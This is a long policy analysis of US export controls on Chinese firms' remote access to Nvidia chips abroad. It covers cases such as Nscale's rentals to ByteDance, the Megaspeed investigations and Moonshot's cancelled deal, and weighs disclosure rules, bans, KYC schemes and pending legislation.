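On February 25, Nvidia told investors that the US government had approved small amounts of H200s for Chinese customers. The company had not yet earned revenue from these chips and did not know whether China would let them in. In March, Jensen Huang, then its chief executive, said that Nvidia had licenses for many Chinese customers and was restarting production. These statements don't show how many H200s reached Chinese data centers.

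Some evidence suggests that customer checks delayed sales. Reuters reported in February that Washington was ready to let ByteDance buy H200s, but that Nvidia had not accepted the proposed conditions, which included know-your-customer (KYC) requirements. Nvidia replied that KYC was not the issue and that the conditions had to be commercially practical. Both accounts can be true if the dispute was about who would do the checks and how much they would cost.

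The dispute provides little information about the remote user list. ByteDance would have customers to name only if it rented out the chips through its cloud business. It might well be reluctant to name them, because its supplier would pass the names to the US government.

Beijing's hesitation probably also made foreign data centers more attractive. A Chinese company that rented B200s in Norway got a better chip and did not need China's permission to import anything.

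### Nscale and ByteDance

The best-documented Chinese cloud customer is ByteDance, a client of the British AI chip rental company Nscale. *ByteDance was Nscale's biggest customer before its IPO* (Dina, 2026) separates what Nscale disclosed from what the Financial Times added.

Nscale filed a prospectus for a US stock market listing on September 18, 2026. It reported revenue of $33.0 million for 2025 and warned that it depended on a few customers, but did not name the largest. An exhibit to an earlier draft, however, named a cloud services contract with Spring (SG) Pte. Ltd. The exhibit was a $105 million loan agreement to finance 2,304 B200 chips at Glomfjord, Norway.

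Neither document mentions ByteDance, the Chinese owner of TikTok, but the Financial Times identified Spring as ByteDance's Singapore subsidiary. In *China's ByteDance gained access to over 2,000 Nvidia B200 chips*, Morales (2026) reports that Spring accounted for 73 percent of Nscale's 2025 revenue, or about $24 million.

The Financial Times reported that the arrangement was legal. Spring would have needed a license to buy any of these chips, but Nscale could buy 2,304 of them and rent them to Spring without anyone having to tell BIS about Spring.

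*Nscale Must Ask Washington for a Licence to Keep Renting Nvidia GPUs* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Nscale's lender, Macquarie, required Nscale to monitor how Spring used the chips and to report suspicious configurations. Macquarie, which had $105 million at risk, therefore had a contractual right to more information about Spring than BIS did.

Bloomberg reported on November 19 that the new rule would require Nscale to apply for a license to keep serving ByteDance in Norway and Iceland, as Faisal describes. The Norwegian chips are far above the rule's threshold. If Nscale was already supplying them when BIS published the rule, it has 90 days, until February 17, 2027, to get permission. Any Icelandic capacity it had not yet started supplying might not get that grace period.

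Nscale's Chinese business may be much larger than the Norwegian contract. AIAIAI.FYI's *Nscale has about $3B in compute leasing deals with Chinese firms* (2026) cites a Financial Times report that its leasing deals with ByteDance, Tencent and other Chinese customers are worth about $3 billion. EconoTimes' *Nscale Signs About $3 Billion in Compute-Leasing Agreements* (2026) adds that the deals are at different stages. The $3 billion therefore doesn't measure how much computing Chinese companies already use. Tencent still only plans to lease the 6,000 chips in Indonesia, and Nscale's talks with Alibaba have apparently not produced a final agreement.

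The Indonesian deal is subject to two license requirements, one because Indonesia is among the five countries named in the November rule and the other because of how much computing power Tencent would receive.

Nscale can probably survive losing ByteDance. ByteDance, its largest customer, provided 52 percent of its $140.6 million revenue in the first half of 2026, but Nscale expects that share to fall below 20 percent for the year as contracts with Microsoft and Anthropic grow. That shift began before the November rule, so a smaller ByteDance share in next year's accounts would not by itself be evidence that the rule worked.

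The company also has a problem with its suppliers. The Financial Times reported that two subsidiaries of Inspur, a Chinese group on the Entity List, supplied the Glomfjord site. Neither subsidiary is itself on the list, but the suspended affiliates rule could restrict dealings with them if it returns in January 2027.

### Megaspeed

Governments are investigating whether Megaspeed, a data center company in Singapore, broke existing rules. Nscale's rentals to ByteDance, by contrast, were apparently lawful.

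Tom's Hardware's *Singapore company allegedly helped China smuggle $2 billion worth of Nvidia AI* summarizes a New York Times investigation that put Megaspeed's purchases of Nvidia hardware at roughly $2 billion. Cryptopolitan's *Megaspeed’s Nvidia imports far exceed usage data, stoking China diversion concerns* (2025) cites Bloomberg's finding that Megaspeed became Southeast Asia's largest buyer of Nvidia hardware in less than three years. Alice Huang, who is not related to Jensen Huang, led the company in 2024.

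The US and Singapore had both opened investigations into Megaspeed by October 2025, according to OECD's *US and Singapore Investigate Megaspeed for Alleged Illegal Supply* (2025). CNA's *Malaysia advises data centres to cut links with US blacklisted firms* (2026) reports that Megaspeed was on a US blacklist by November 2026.

What Megaspeed did with the chips is disputed, and one allegation is that it sent some to China. Bloomberg found that Megaspeed's imports did not match the chips running in its known data centers. That gap is a good reason to investigate, but the missing chips could be in storage or in data centers that reporters didn't know about.

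Investigators are also asking whether Megaspeed, though registered in Singapore, is in practice a Chinese company. It split from a Chinese games company, 7Road, in 2023. Thairath Online, citing Bloomberg, reports that Megaspeed imported equipment worth thousands of times its cash on hand without explaining who paid for it. If Megaspeed's ultimate parent was headquartered in China, its suppliers needed licenses for every advanced chip they sold it, even if the chips never left Malaysia.

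*U.S. tightens controls on remote access to AI technology amid Nvidia fallout* (McQue, 2026) describes Megaspeed as suspected of selling Chinese companies remote access. Before November 19, such sales would mostly have been legal for a company with no Chinese parent. The suspicion is easy to confuse with the smuggling allegation because smuggling chips and running a data center for Chinese customers can both involve large imports and little public information.

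Megaspeed denies all the allegations, and Nvidia has denied that the company has ties to China. The Information's *Commerce Department Finalizing Long-Awaited AI Remote Access Rule* includes the headline of another investigation, which puts Nvidia chip sales to China involving Alice Huang at more than $7 billion. That figure is for alleged sales to China, so it can't simply replace the $2 billion estimate of Megaspeed's purchases.

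A remote user list like the January one would have given BIS names to compare with Megaspeed's customers and perhaps with whoever was financing the company. It would not have helped BIS find missing servers, and a company willing to smuggle chips would probably also be willing to leave a customer off the list.

### Moonshot

Moonshot, the Beijing company that develops the Kimi models, has reportedly tried several ways of getting Nvidia chips. On July 22, 2026, Michael Kratsios, the White House's science and technology policy director, accused it of training on GB300s in Thailand to get around US controls. Renting chips abroad in this way was usually lawful at the time, but Caijing, which reported the accusation, listed some exceptions, such as using a shell company to deceive the provider.

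BIS then began to examine how Chinese companies rent Nvidia chips abroad, according to *US reviews China's remote access to Nvidia chips* (Stanciuc, 2026). Moonshot kept looking for computing power, and *Moonshot AI reportedly seeking access to Nvidia GPUs through European neoclouds* (Hess, 2026) describes an attempt to rent chips in Europe in early November.

A few days later, Bloomberg reported on documents that show a deal for Moonshot AI to rent 32 servers of Nvidia B300 chips inside China (Stan 2026, *Documents show Moonshot AI renting Nvidia B300 servers in China*). Moonshot disputes the documents. If they are genuine, the chips were almost certainly smuggled, because BIS presumes denial for B300s going to China. There would therefore have been no license application in which to name Moonshot.

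The clearest sign of the November rule's effect came within days of its release. The Information's *China’s Moonshot AI Scraps $150 Million Deal to Access Nvidia Chips* reports, on the word of two unnamed people, that Moonshot abandoned a rental of Blackwell chips in Indonesia after the announcement. At the late-November price of $7.19 an hour, a B300 costs about $63,000 a year to rent:

150,000,000 ÷ 63,000 ≈ 2,400 chip-years

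That would be 2,400 chips for one year or 800 for three. The contract would have had to last more than ten years to stay within 222 B300s, the most that can go to restricted companies without exceeding the threshold, so the deal was almost certainly large enough to need a license.

Moonshot expects the gap between its major releases to grow from six months to a year or longer if it loses all overseas cloud access, according to people familiar with the matter cited in The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026).

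If development time depended only on computing, this forecast would imply that about half of Moonshot's computing is overseas. This inference is crude because a company can change its plans or train a smaller model. The forecast also assumes that Moonshot would lose all its overseas computing, which the November rule does not require. Moonshot can still rent smaller clusters, ask providers to apply for licenses, or look for capacity in the United States.

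### Customers and operators respond

Some companies had started to respond before BIS issued the rule. Bot Mutiny's *Chinese AI Firms Are Rushing to Rent Nvidia Chips Abroad, Reuters Reports* (2026) relays a November 12 Reuters report based on three unnamed sources. A major Chinese cloud provider had discussed whether to secure overseas capacity, and other companies had contacted data centers about reserving it. They feared that a scandal involving Jensen Huang, who has since left Nvidia, would help a bill on remote access pass Congress.

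Nvidia was reportedly also tightening its own terms, with a quota requiring its cloud partners to have at least 51 percent non-Chinese customers (Downing, 2026, *Nvidia cracks down on overseas cloud AI GPU rentals for China*). If the quota is measured in chips, an operator with 10,000 B300s could still rent 4,900 of them to Chinese companies, about 22 times the amount that triggers a license under the November rule. The quota would mainly affect operators that depended on one or two Chinese customers, as Nscale did in 2025.

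Downing also reports that a rack of B300s had reached $2.8 million on the black market. Such a high price suggests that buyers in China still badly wanted Nvidia chips and could not easily get them elsewhere.

After the rule came out, the price of legal rentals fell. Renting a B300 cost $7.72 an hour at the end of October and $7.19 on November 24, a drop of 7 percent, according to a Liquid Compute index cited by the Business Times. *B300 rental prices fall as Asia’s data centres look for US buyers* (Stan, 2026) quotes Liquid Compute's chief executive as saying that Asian data centers were "trying to broker it into the US."

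This is roughly what would happen if Chinese customers were leaving, but the price evidence is weak. The first price predates the rule, so the fall may have started before the rule too, and the rush to reserve capacity in early November should have pushed prices up. Investors were also becoming more doubtful about AI infrastructure spending in general.

Moving a large rental from Indonesia to the United States would avoid the limit on computing for Chinese companies, but moving it to Europe would not. If Asian operators fill their sites with American customers, some Chinese companies could in principle rent the American capacity those customers leave behind, though an American provider might refuse them for political reasons.

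The available reports describe canceled and pending deals. They don't mention contracts being split into smaller ones, but this could be happening unreported, since a rental of 200 B300s may not need an application and neither party has any reason to announce it.

Chinese companies are also trying to rely more on domestic chips. Radar Digital's *TSMC and Samsung restrict chips to China; Moonshot cancels US$ 150 million* (2026) reports that Alibaba is using more of its own chips and that Tencent expects a delay to its Hunyuan model. In the Korean newspaper article *中기업, 엔비디아 칩 수급난… AI 반도체 공급망 구축 박차*, 박 (2026) also expects Chinese companies to concentrate on chips they develop themselves.

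But Chinese companies that design their own chips still need someone to manufacture them. Radar Digital also reports that TSMC and Samsung suspended supplies to China, and Garcia Herrero explains that the November rule requires licenses for chips they make from Chinese designs. Chinese companies may therefore need more domestically designed chips just as foreign manufacturers become less willing to make them.

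Experts whom AFP interviewed for Deccan Chronicle's *US Chip Curbs Threaten to Derail China's AI Labs* (2026) expected less access to chips in the short term but a stronger incentive for Beijing to speed up its own chipmaking. A rule that slowed Chinese developers in 2027 might also leave them less dependent on American chips a few years later.

### Steps by host governments

Malaysia faces the hardest choice. It attracted RM123.5 billion of data center and cloud investment in the first nine months of 2026 (Mustaffa, 2026, *‘Sudden chill amid a boom’*), and some of the projects depend on demand from Chinese AI companies. Investors and lenders are now reassessing the risks.

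To address smuggling, the Malaysian government has required a permit since July 2025 to export or transship advanced AI chips of American origin. The requirement doesn't cover remote use of the chips.

Its latest step is slightly closer to a restriction on cloud access. CNA reported on November 24, 2026 that Malaysian data center operators were being advised not to host, lease space to or serve seven companies on US blacklists, including Megaspeed. An operator could follow this advice and still rent chips to an unlisted Chinese company.

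Another case illustrates why blacklists may not be enough. The Business Times cites a New York Times report that Speedmatrix operated Nvidia chips for Alibaba at a data center in Johor owned by YTL, a Malaysian group. Because the building's owner, the chips' operator and the user were apparently separate companies, YTL could check its direct customer against a list of seven names without learning much about Alibaba.

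Singapore has mainly used its ordinary criminal law. In February 2025, it charged three men with fraud for allegedly lying to server suppliers about where the equipment would go. Fraud law could also apply to a customer who lies to a Singaporean cloud provider about who will use its chips, even if the provider broke no US rule. Singapore also confirmed that it was examining whether Megaspeed had violated local rules, but did not specify which ones.

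These governments may have to do more if Congress passes new export control measures. Wen (2026) reports in *US chip curbs put South-east Asia’s data centre ambitions to the test* that US lawmakers want to add several to the annual defense bill.

### Which changes the rules caused

No public evidence shows that the January user list has reduced anyone's cloud access. The dispute over ByteDance's H200s is the closest example, but it concerned customer checks in general. The list also can't have caused what happened in Norway, Indonesia or Malaysia, because it doesn't apply there.

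Other kinds of disclosure have had more visible effects. A loan agreement that Nscale had to file with the US securities regulator helped reveal who its largest customer was. The filing was required because investors needed to know about the company's contracts, and it would not have happened if Nscale had stayed out of American stock markets.

The November license requirement is a much more convincing explanation for why Nscale had to apply and why Moonshot abandoned its deal in Indonesia. The timing fits, and both rentals were large enough to need a license. But Moonshot has not confirmed its reason, and the fact that Indonesia is one of the five countries may have mattered as much as the limit on computing for Chinese companies.

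Delays to Chinese models are harder to attribute. The Business Times reports that Z.AI, another Chinese developer, had planned to release its GLM-5.5 model in November. One source blamed the delay partly on American companies' safeguards against distillation, the training of a model on a more capable model's answers. The same source said the new computing restrictions could push the launch into the first quarter of 2027 or later. The News International's *US chip curbs and distillation crackdown slow Chinese AI model rollouts* (2026) attributes delays at both Z.AI and DeepSeek to the same two causes. The rule took effect on November 19, so it can explain little of any delay that had already happened by then.

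It is also too early to measure how much computing Chinese companies have lost. During the 90-day period for existing providers, ByteDance could still lawfully be using all 2,304 of its B200s in Norway. If BIS grants most of the licenses that existing providers request, large rentals may continue with more government supervision. If it refuses them, the effect should start to appear in February, when providers such as Nscale would have to find other customers for their chips.

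## Disclosure compared with bans and continuous monitoring

When BIS decides on applications like Nscale's, it will also be choosing between two policies. If it refuses most of them, the November 2026 rule will work much like a ban on large rentals. If it approves most of them with conditions, restricted companies will be able to keep renting chips as long as BIS knows about it. The case for relying on disclosure in this way has four premises:

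1. Officials don't know enough about who uses chips remotely.
2. Applicants can find out.
3. Officials will act on what applicants tell them.
4. Honesty costs an applicant less than the penalty for lying.

### Testing the premises

Officials lacked information about some rentals abroad. For example, BIS had no routine way to learn that Nscale's largest customer was a ByteDance subsidiary. The best objection to requiring disclosure is that a customer's name is not the information officials need most. BIS's own practice supports this objection, because in 2024 it asked data centers in a voluntary program to describe what each customer did with the computing. The reply is that a name lets officials start asking questions. This is fairly convincing for an Osaka data center with three Chinese customers, but much less so for one in Shenzhen with hundreds.

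The chip industry has doubted that applicants can get the information they would have to disclose. The Semiconductor Industry Association wanted any headquarters test to be simple because its members sell to so many foreign customers, and those members know even less about their customers' customers. Heim and colleagues' work on cloud providers suggests putting the duty on the provider, which already has the contracts and billing records. But this answers the objection only by changing who has to disclose, and it doesn't help much when the provider's customer is a reseller.

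Congress seems unconvinced that officials will act on what they learn. The AI OVERWATCH Act, a chip export bill now included in the annual defense bill, would require the Commerce Department to make certain promises to Congress before it licenses exports of less advanced AI chips to countries of concern. One is that the exports will not "facilitate remote access by unauthorized parties," according to WBIW's *Banks secures inclusion of his Overwatch Act in NDAA* (2026). In July, the office of the bill's Senate sponsor described the same requirement (Office of Senator Jim Banks, 2026). Lawmakers would have less reason to demand this promise if they trusted BIS to use its discretion well.

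The certification could also make disclosure more useful, because an official who has to promise Congress that no unauthorized party will get access has good reason to read and question the list of remote users. An earlier House version, *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (Mast, 2026), went further and proposed sending congressional committees a copy of each license application, presumably including the user list, at least 30 days before approval. However, there may be few lists to review because Nvidia has stopped selling licensed H200s to China, according to *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026).

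Whether honesty is cheaper than lying depends on the chance of getting caught. Suppose an operator expects to lose $20 million in profit if it names a certain customer. For a $60 million chip order, the maximum civil penalty is $120 million:

20 ÷ 120 ≈ 17%

An operator that cares only about money will hide the customer if it thinks the chance of paying that penalty is below 17 percent. David Peters, the BIS enforcement chief, has similarly argued that maximum penalties are too low. The Senate bill would raise the maximum to four times the transaction's value, which would lower that threshold to about 8 percent. The actual chance of paying may be even lower when the customer is hidden behind a reseller, and a Chinese operator may never pay an American fine.

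The better reply is that an operator wanting each new generation of Nvidia chips risks losing access to them, and Nvidia can refuse to sell without proving anything in court. That threat does little to deter an operator that has stopped buying American chips.

### Banning service to restricted companies

A ban would bar data center operators from providing computing on American chips to any restricted company. Congress could write the ban into law, or BIS could require a license for every such rental and deny every application. Officials would no longer have to judge whether a customer's chatbot was harmless or count the chips it used, because evidence that a restricted company had used the machines would be enough to show a violation.

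Restrictions on remote access have substantial support. In June 2026, the advocacy group FDD Action (2026) publicized a coalition letter that called on Congress to restrict remote access by companies affiliated with China. The letter also backed location checks for chips and stricter export controls. The coalition argued that these measures address vulnerabilities that would otherwise help Beijing challenge US national security.

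But a ban still requires information. The Osaka operator would still have to find out whether its Singaporean reseller had a Chinese customer, and the customer would have more reason to hide because it could no longer apply for permission. Disclosure at least gives an honest restricted company a lawful way to rent American chips, whereas under a ban it would have to give them up or deceive someone.

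A ban would also stop a lot of harmless work. BIS exempted recommender systems from the November rule because it didn't consider them a comparable threat, and a complete ban would include them. Supporters of a ban could reply that operators often can't tell recommendations from model training, so any exemption would encourage false descriptions of the work. That is a serious problem with very large customers, but a weaker reason to refuse eight chips to a Chinese retailer.

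Congress has been more willing to ban chip sales than rentals. The defense bill would bar sales of Nvidia's Blackwell chips to China for at least 18 months, but published descriptions of its text mention a license requirement for remote access.

### The Remote Access Security Act

The *Remote Access Security Act*, the main bill on cloud access, would let BIS control remote access but would not ban anything by itself. The version the U.S. House passed would amend the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, which gives BIS most of its powers. That law lets BIS control exports, reexports and in-country transfers, and the bill would add "remote access" to this list throughout the law, including in the sections on licenses and penalties.

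The bill defines remote access as a foreign person's use of an item under US jurisdiction, over a network, from somewhere other than the item's location. The Commerce Secretary must also determine that the use could pose a serious risk to national security or foreign policy. It is unclear whether the Secretary would have to decide this for each customer or could decide it once for a whole category, such as every chip above a certain TPP. A single decision would be much easier to administer.

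Unlike the November rule, the bill's definition has no exception for chips in the United States. A Beijing company that rents 10,000 B200s in Texas needs no license today, but BIS could require one under the bill. The definition also covers "negligent" access, while the November rule requires knowledge. Read literally, "negligent" describes the user, which makes little sense. If lawmakers meant the provider, BIS could penalize an operator that carelessly failed to notice a customer's Chinese parent company. The bill would not lower the standard of intent for crimes.

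Descriptions of the bill often make it sound stronger than it is. FDD Action's summary includes a requirement for US providers to adopt KYC controls, but the House text has no such requirement. Bloomberg Government's *BGOV Bill Analysis* (2026) describes a ban on remote access to controlled items without a license, but there would be no ban until BIS wrote a rule. BIS would have to keep two congressional committees informed about any rule and its likely effect on the US economy, but would not need their approval.

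The House passed the bill on January 12, 2026, by 369 votes to 22. Chemical Facility Security News' *HR 2683 Passes in House* (2026) reports that all 22 opponents were Republicans, that the debate lasted less than 14 minutes, and that the bill authorizes no new funding. BIS would therefore have to supervise cloud rentals in the United States as well, with enforcement resources that its head considers inadequate.

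The bill then stalled in the Senate. Senator David McCormick had introduced a companion bill on December 17, 2025, according to wtfvote.us' bill-tracking page *Remote Access Security Act*. The Senate sent the companion bill to the Banking Committee, and PolicySoup's *H.R. 2683 (119th) Passage Likelihood* lists the House bill in the same committee.

The idea could also become law through the defense bill. On December 3, the committee's chairman, Tim Scott, signaled support for a group of chip bills for the first time (Political Wire, *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill*, 2026). Faisal describes Scott as the last lawmaker whose approval was needed. A senior House Republican released the defense bill's text, more than 4,000 pages long, on December 8. According to *US House set to consider defense bill with new China chip restrictions* (Shepardson and Freifeld, 2026), the bill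 would make the department start requiring licenses for remote use of AI chips, and the House could vote on it that week.

Faisal attributes the remote-access language to McCormick, so it is probably related to the earlier bill. But the House had voted only to let BIS require licenses. Obliging BIS to require them would prevent a later administration from dropping the policy. BIS might argue that the November rule already meets the obligation, but that would be doubtful if the final text covers access itself, because the November rule controls chips going to certain data centers and nothing in Texas.

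### Does BIS already have the authority?

Supporters of a new law generally assume that BIS can't regulate cloud access properly without one. Their best evidence is BIS's 2009 opinion on computing capacity. The House bill also supports their view, since it would be odd to add "remote access" to so many sections if the existing wording already covered it.

BIS can answer that it regulates the hardware and so can set terms for its use. When an operator in Osaka starts renting its B200s to a Chinese company, the end use arguably changes even though the chips don't move, which would make the rental an in-country transfer. The November rule depends on this argument for customers who start renting after the chips are delivered.

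The argument seems reasonably strong when a Chinese company takes over a whole cluster for several years. It is weaker when a company rents a few chips for an afternoon, because the operator could say that the end use was always "cloud computing" and the end user was always the operator itself. The argument fails for data centers in the United States, because an in-country transfer has to take place within a foreign country, and a chip that goes from a factory in Arizona to a data center in Texas never leaves the United States.

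An operator would have trouble getting a court to settle the question. The 2018 law exempts BIS's export control work from most of the Administrative Procedure Act, including the sections under which companies usually sue agencies. An operator might have to wait until BIS sought a penalty and then argue in its defense that BIS had exceeded its powers. BIS could not then count on deference to its interpretation, because the Supreme Court told judges in *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024) to interpret ambiguous laws for themselves.

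If the defense bill becomes law with the remote-access provision, most of this dispute will matter only for older rentals. If Congress drops the provision, an operator's lawyers will probably cite this as evidence that BIS lacks the power. Courts usually give such evidence little weight, since Congress can reject a bill for many reasons, including a belief that the agency doesn't need it.

### The 2024 plan to identify cloud customers

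In January 2024 the Commerce Department proposed a rule to regulate American cloud providers under emergency economic powers rather than export control law. Those powers don't depend on anything being exported. Executive Order 13984 had invoked them in 2021 because foreign hackers were renting American servers to attack American targets.

The proposal would have required US IaaS providers to find out which customers were foreign, collect each one's name, address, contact details, means of payment and internet addresses, and identify its beneficial owners. Providers would also have had to make their foreign resellers do the same. They would have kept the records, certified their procedures every year and reported only certain customers to the government, particularly foreign ones training large AI models that could help with cyberattacks. The department could then have restricted particular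 customers or countries.

This would have covered the rentals in Texas that export rules miss, but not an Osaka operator with no American owner or cloud supplier. Identifying a customer's beneficial owners also often would not have revealed its ultimate parent.

The comment period closed in April 2024, and the department does not appear to have issued a final rule. In January 2025, President Trump revoked the separate 2023 order that was the basis for the reports on AI training. The 2021 order remained in effect, so the department could in principle have continued with the identity checks.

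IANS's *US Lawmakers Target China AI Loophole with Cloud Security Act* (2026) describes a later and much milder proposal, a June 2026 bill from Representatives Josh Gottheimer and John Moolenaar that would let cloud providers voluntarily report suspected misuse to the department. This could help an honest provider that worries about the legal risk of reporting its own customer, but a provider that prefers not to know about misuse would have nothing to report.

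### Approving data centers in advance

BIS asked for far more information in a new data center version of its Validated End User (VEU) program, created in October 2024. A VEU is a company that BIS has vetted and that can then receive specified goods without a separate license for each shipment. The data center version applied in countries where advanced AI chips needed a license, except those in Country Group D:5 (Federal Register, 2024). An operator in the United Arab Emirates could apply, for example, but not one in Shenzhen.

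| | January 2026 list | Data Center VEU |
|---|---|---|
| Which customers? | Intended renters connected to any of eight destinations | All current and potential customers, unless a law or other exceptional circumstance prevented it |
| What about their use of the chips? | Nothing required | A description of each customer's use |
| How often? | Once, with no express duty to update | Every six months, plus prompt reports of material changes |
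| Can US officials visit? | Only through BIS's ordinary checks | Yes, the operator had to agree to on-site reviews |
| What does the company get? | Case-by-case review of one application | Shipments without individual licenses |

Applicants also had to explain their dealings with blacklisted companies, how much computing different uses needed, how they logged activity and how they controlled customers' accounts. BIS could attach conditions to an approval. One example it gave was a promise not to give countries or companies of concern more than a set amount of computing power, an early form of the limit in the November 2026 rule.

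Reports six months apart could still miss short cloud rentals. The end-of-June report had to list "current" customers, so a company that rented chips from January to March might not have appeared in it, although the operator also had to describe how it was using its computing. The operator also had to report material changes promptly, but this would help only if it considered that customer important enough.

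Few companies would have accepted these terms without something in return, and BIS expected only ten applications. The program appealed to operators that planned to buy chips repeatedly in countries where each purchase needed a license, but a Japanese operator that could already buy chips freely had no reason to apply.

The host government also had to give the United States assurances about safe and secure use. This requirement made joining the program slower, but it meant that inspectors would arrive with the government's consent. About three months later, before the program had much time to attract applicants, BIS replaced it with two new versions in the AI Diffusion Rule, which it then abandoned. No approval of a data center under the original program seems to have become public.

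The idea reappeared in Congress in Mast's June amendment, which would have let "trusted" American companies send chips to most countries without certain licenses. Each company would have needed strong KYC standards, security for remote access, and a yearly audit or formal statement of compliance. Owners in countries of concern could have held no more than 10 percent of the company, and most of its computing power would have had to stay in the United States. Summaries of the December bill don't mention this exemption, so it may have been dropped.

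### Continuous customer checks

Egan and Heim (2023), in *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers*, proposed that compute providers check large customers whether or not a chip export was pending. They borrowed the idea from banks, which verify customers and report suspicious activity. The government and the industry would agree on a threshold of computing power high enough to leave out almost everyone except developers of the most advanced models. Providers would identify customers above the threshold, keep records and report high-risk cases. The government could tell a provider to refuse or suspend a customer, and would adjust the threshold as technology changed.

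In 2024, Heim and colleagues developed the provider's role further, calling for providers to secure their machines, keep records, verify what customers were doing and help enforce the rules. A provider doing this would notice when a customer went from using 100 chips to 5,000, a change that might not appear in a license application filed the year before.

Disclosure rules can also produce too many reports, as they have in banking. American banks and other financial companies filed about 4.6 million suspicious activity reports in fiscal year 2023. Banks tend to report too much because they may have to pay a large fine for reporting too little, and the excess reports waste officials' time. The high threshold in Egan and Heim's proposal addresses this problem well, because few customers rent thousands of advanced chips at once. It is less helpful against a company that splits its work among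 ten providers, unless the providers or the government can combine their records.

No government is known to run the complete scheme. The 2024 proposal would have established parts of it in the United States, and the customer checks in the November 2026 rule establish other parts abroad. Both resemble the academic proposals, but officials may not have drawn on them.

Nvidia has gone further than BIS on hardware monitoring. According to Faisal, it announced on November 30, 2026, that cloud companies outside the United States that specialize in AI chips would have to use its Fleet Intelligence software, which can track processors for US government audits. A year earlier, Nvidia's tracking software was optional for operators. The change makes continuous hardware monitoring more realistic, but the software still doesn't identify the customer, so BIS would need to combine its data with the operator's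 records.

### The argument for keeping rental open

Egan and Heim also gave the main argument for preferring rentals to sales, which is that a government loses most of its control over chips once the buyer has them. With a rental, the government can limit the amount of computing, change the limit and suspend access at any time. On this view, a Chinese company that rents chips in Osaka is safer for the United States than the same company with its own chips in Shenzhen, and a strict ban on rentals could encourage the company to buy smuggled chips.

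The argument is strongest when a company needs the chips continuously. If a company uses rented chips in Osaka to run a chatbot for two million people and the foreign operator cuts it off, it needs other chips immediately or the service stops. The operator has real influence over the company for as long as it depends on the rental.

Training is different because the customer can keep the finished model. Suppose a company rents 5,000 B200s and wants to repeat the final training run of DeepSeek's V3, which took about 2.79 million hours on chips as fast as the H200. By TPP, a B200 is about 2.27 times as fast:

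2,788,000 ÷ (2.27 × 5,000) ≈ 246 hours ≈ 10 days

This assumes that the company uses the B200s as efficiently as DeepSeek used its chips. Even if the run took three times as long, it would be over in about a month. The Data Center VEU program's six-monthly reports would usually have come too late for anyone to interrupt it. To stop a run of this size, the operator would have to recognize it within days and be willing to lose a customer, or BIS would have to learn about it and persuade a foreign company to act just as quickly.

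Defenders of rental can reply that developers rarely stop after training one model. They keep running experiments and training new models, and they need chips to run the finished ones for users. Moonshot reportedly fears much longer gaps between releases if it loses foreign computing, which suggests that the loss would hurt even a company that already has good models. Cutting off access can therefore slow a developer down, although the developer keeps the models it has already trained.

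A cloud operator can monitor rented chips much better than a seller can monitor chips it has sold, but it loses this advantage if it doesn't know, or doesn't want to know, who its reseller's customers are. Supporters of open rental therefore need the customer checks that many cloud companies dislike. Without them, a restricted company can get most of the benefits of owning chips by renting them, while officials learn little more than they would about a smuggled server.

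Another disagreement is over whether renting American chips to Chinese developers keeps them dependent on American technology. Renting to them might reduce demand for Chinese chips, and refusing would increase it. But Beijing has strong reasons to support domestic chips whatever the United States does, as its hesitation over H200 imports showed. Rentals may slow that effort somewhat but are unlikely to stop it.

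### Industry's objections

Cloud companies and chip sellers object that customer checks are expensive, involve confidential information and might drive customers away. The expense is much smaller relative to revenue for large customers. At the late-November rental price, a customer renting 223 B300s, just enough to exceed the November threshold, would pay about $14 million a year. If a thorough investigation of a customer's owners cost a hypothetical $50,000, that would be less than half a percent of the revenue from this customer, but about 10 percent of the revenue from a customer renting one server of eight B300s. Cost is therefore a good reason to exempt customers below a threshold, but a weak reason to exempt the largest ones.

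Concerns about confidentiality are harder to dismiss, since rivals could use a customer list to decide whom to approach, and the list may reveal who is about to train a new model. US law already keeps license applications from the public, and the Remote Access Security Act would extend that protection to applications to provide remote access. But US officials would still see customers' names, so this protection will not reassure a Chinese company that fears sanctions.

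Some customers would probably leave for that reason, but they would have few places to go if every provider with American chips had to make the same checks. A Malaysian operator wouldn't lose its customer to a Japanese one under a rule that covers both. It could lose the customer to an American provider that the rule doesn't cover, or to a Chinese provider with Chinese chips. The first loss results from how BIS wrote the rule, and Congress could prevent it by covering chips in the United States as well. The second is harder to avoid, and will become more likely as Chinese chips improve.

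In February 2026, Nvidia objected that conditions on H200 sales had to be commercially practical, yet by the end of the year it was imposing a quota and tracking software on its cloud customers. It evidently considers some monitoring practical, at least when the alternative might be a stricter law.

### Host countries' objections

A government may accept that the United States can control exports from its own territory and still object when BIS tells a local company whom it can serve. If a Malaysian company rents computers in Johor to a Chinese company, both may be obeying Malaysian law. Malaysia's home minister said in 2024 that the country recognizes only sanctions imposed by the UN Security Council. The government's November 2026 advice about seven companies on US blacklists is therefore a notable concession, although it has not imposed a general ban on operators serving Chinese companies.

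The objection succeeded in 1982, when the Reagan administration tried to stop European companies from supplying equipment based on American technology for a Soviet gas pipeline. Britain and France ordered companies to fulfill their contracts anyway, and Reagan lifted the restrictions within five months. The European governments had a strong position because the companies already had much of what they needed, whereas a data center operator that expects to buy new Nvidia chips every year is in a much weaker position.

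BIS usually answers that its jurisdiction follows the chips, so an operator that doesn't want American rules can buy something else. Operators do have that choice, but this argument doesn't give BIS inspectors a right to enter a building in Johor or require a Malaysian court to help them. BIS has tried to get cooperation by warning countries that tolerate evasion. Stan reports that the possible penalties include adding parties to the Entity List.

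Disclosure is easier for a host government to accept than a ban, because local companies can keep their customers. But a government might not want a foreign agency to hold a list of everyone who rents computers in its territory. Under the 2024 program, the United States needed the host government's assurances before it approved a data center. The November rule has no similar step, so a Malaysian operator may have to hand over its customers' names before its own government has agreed.
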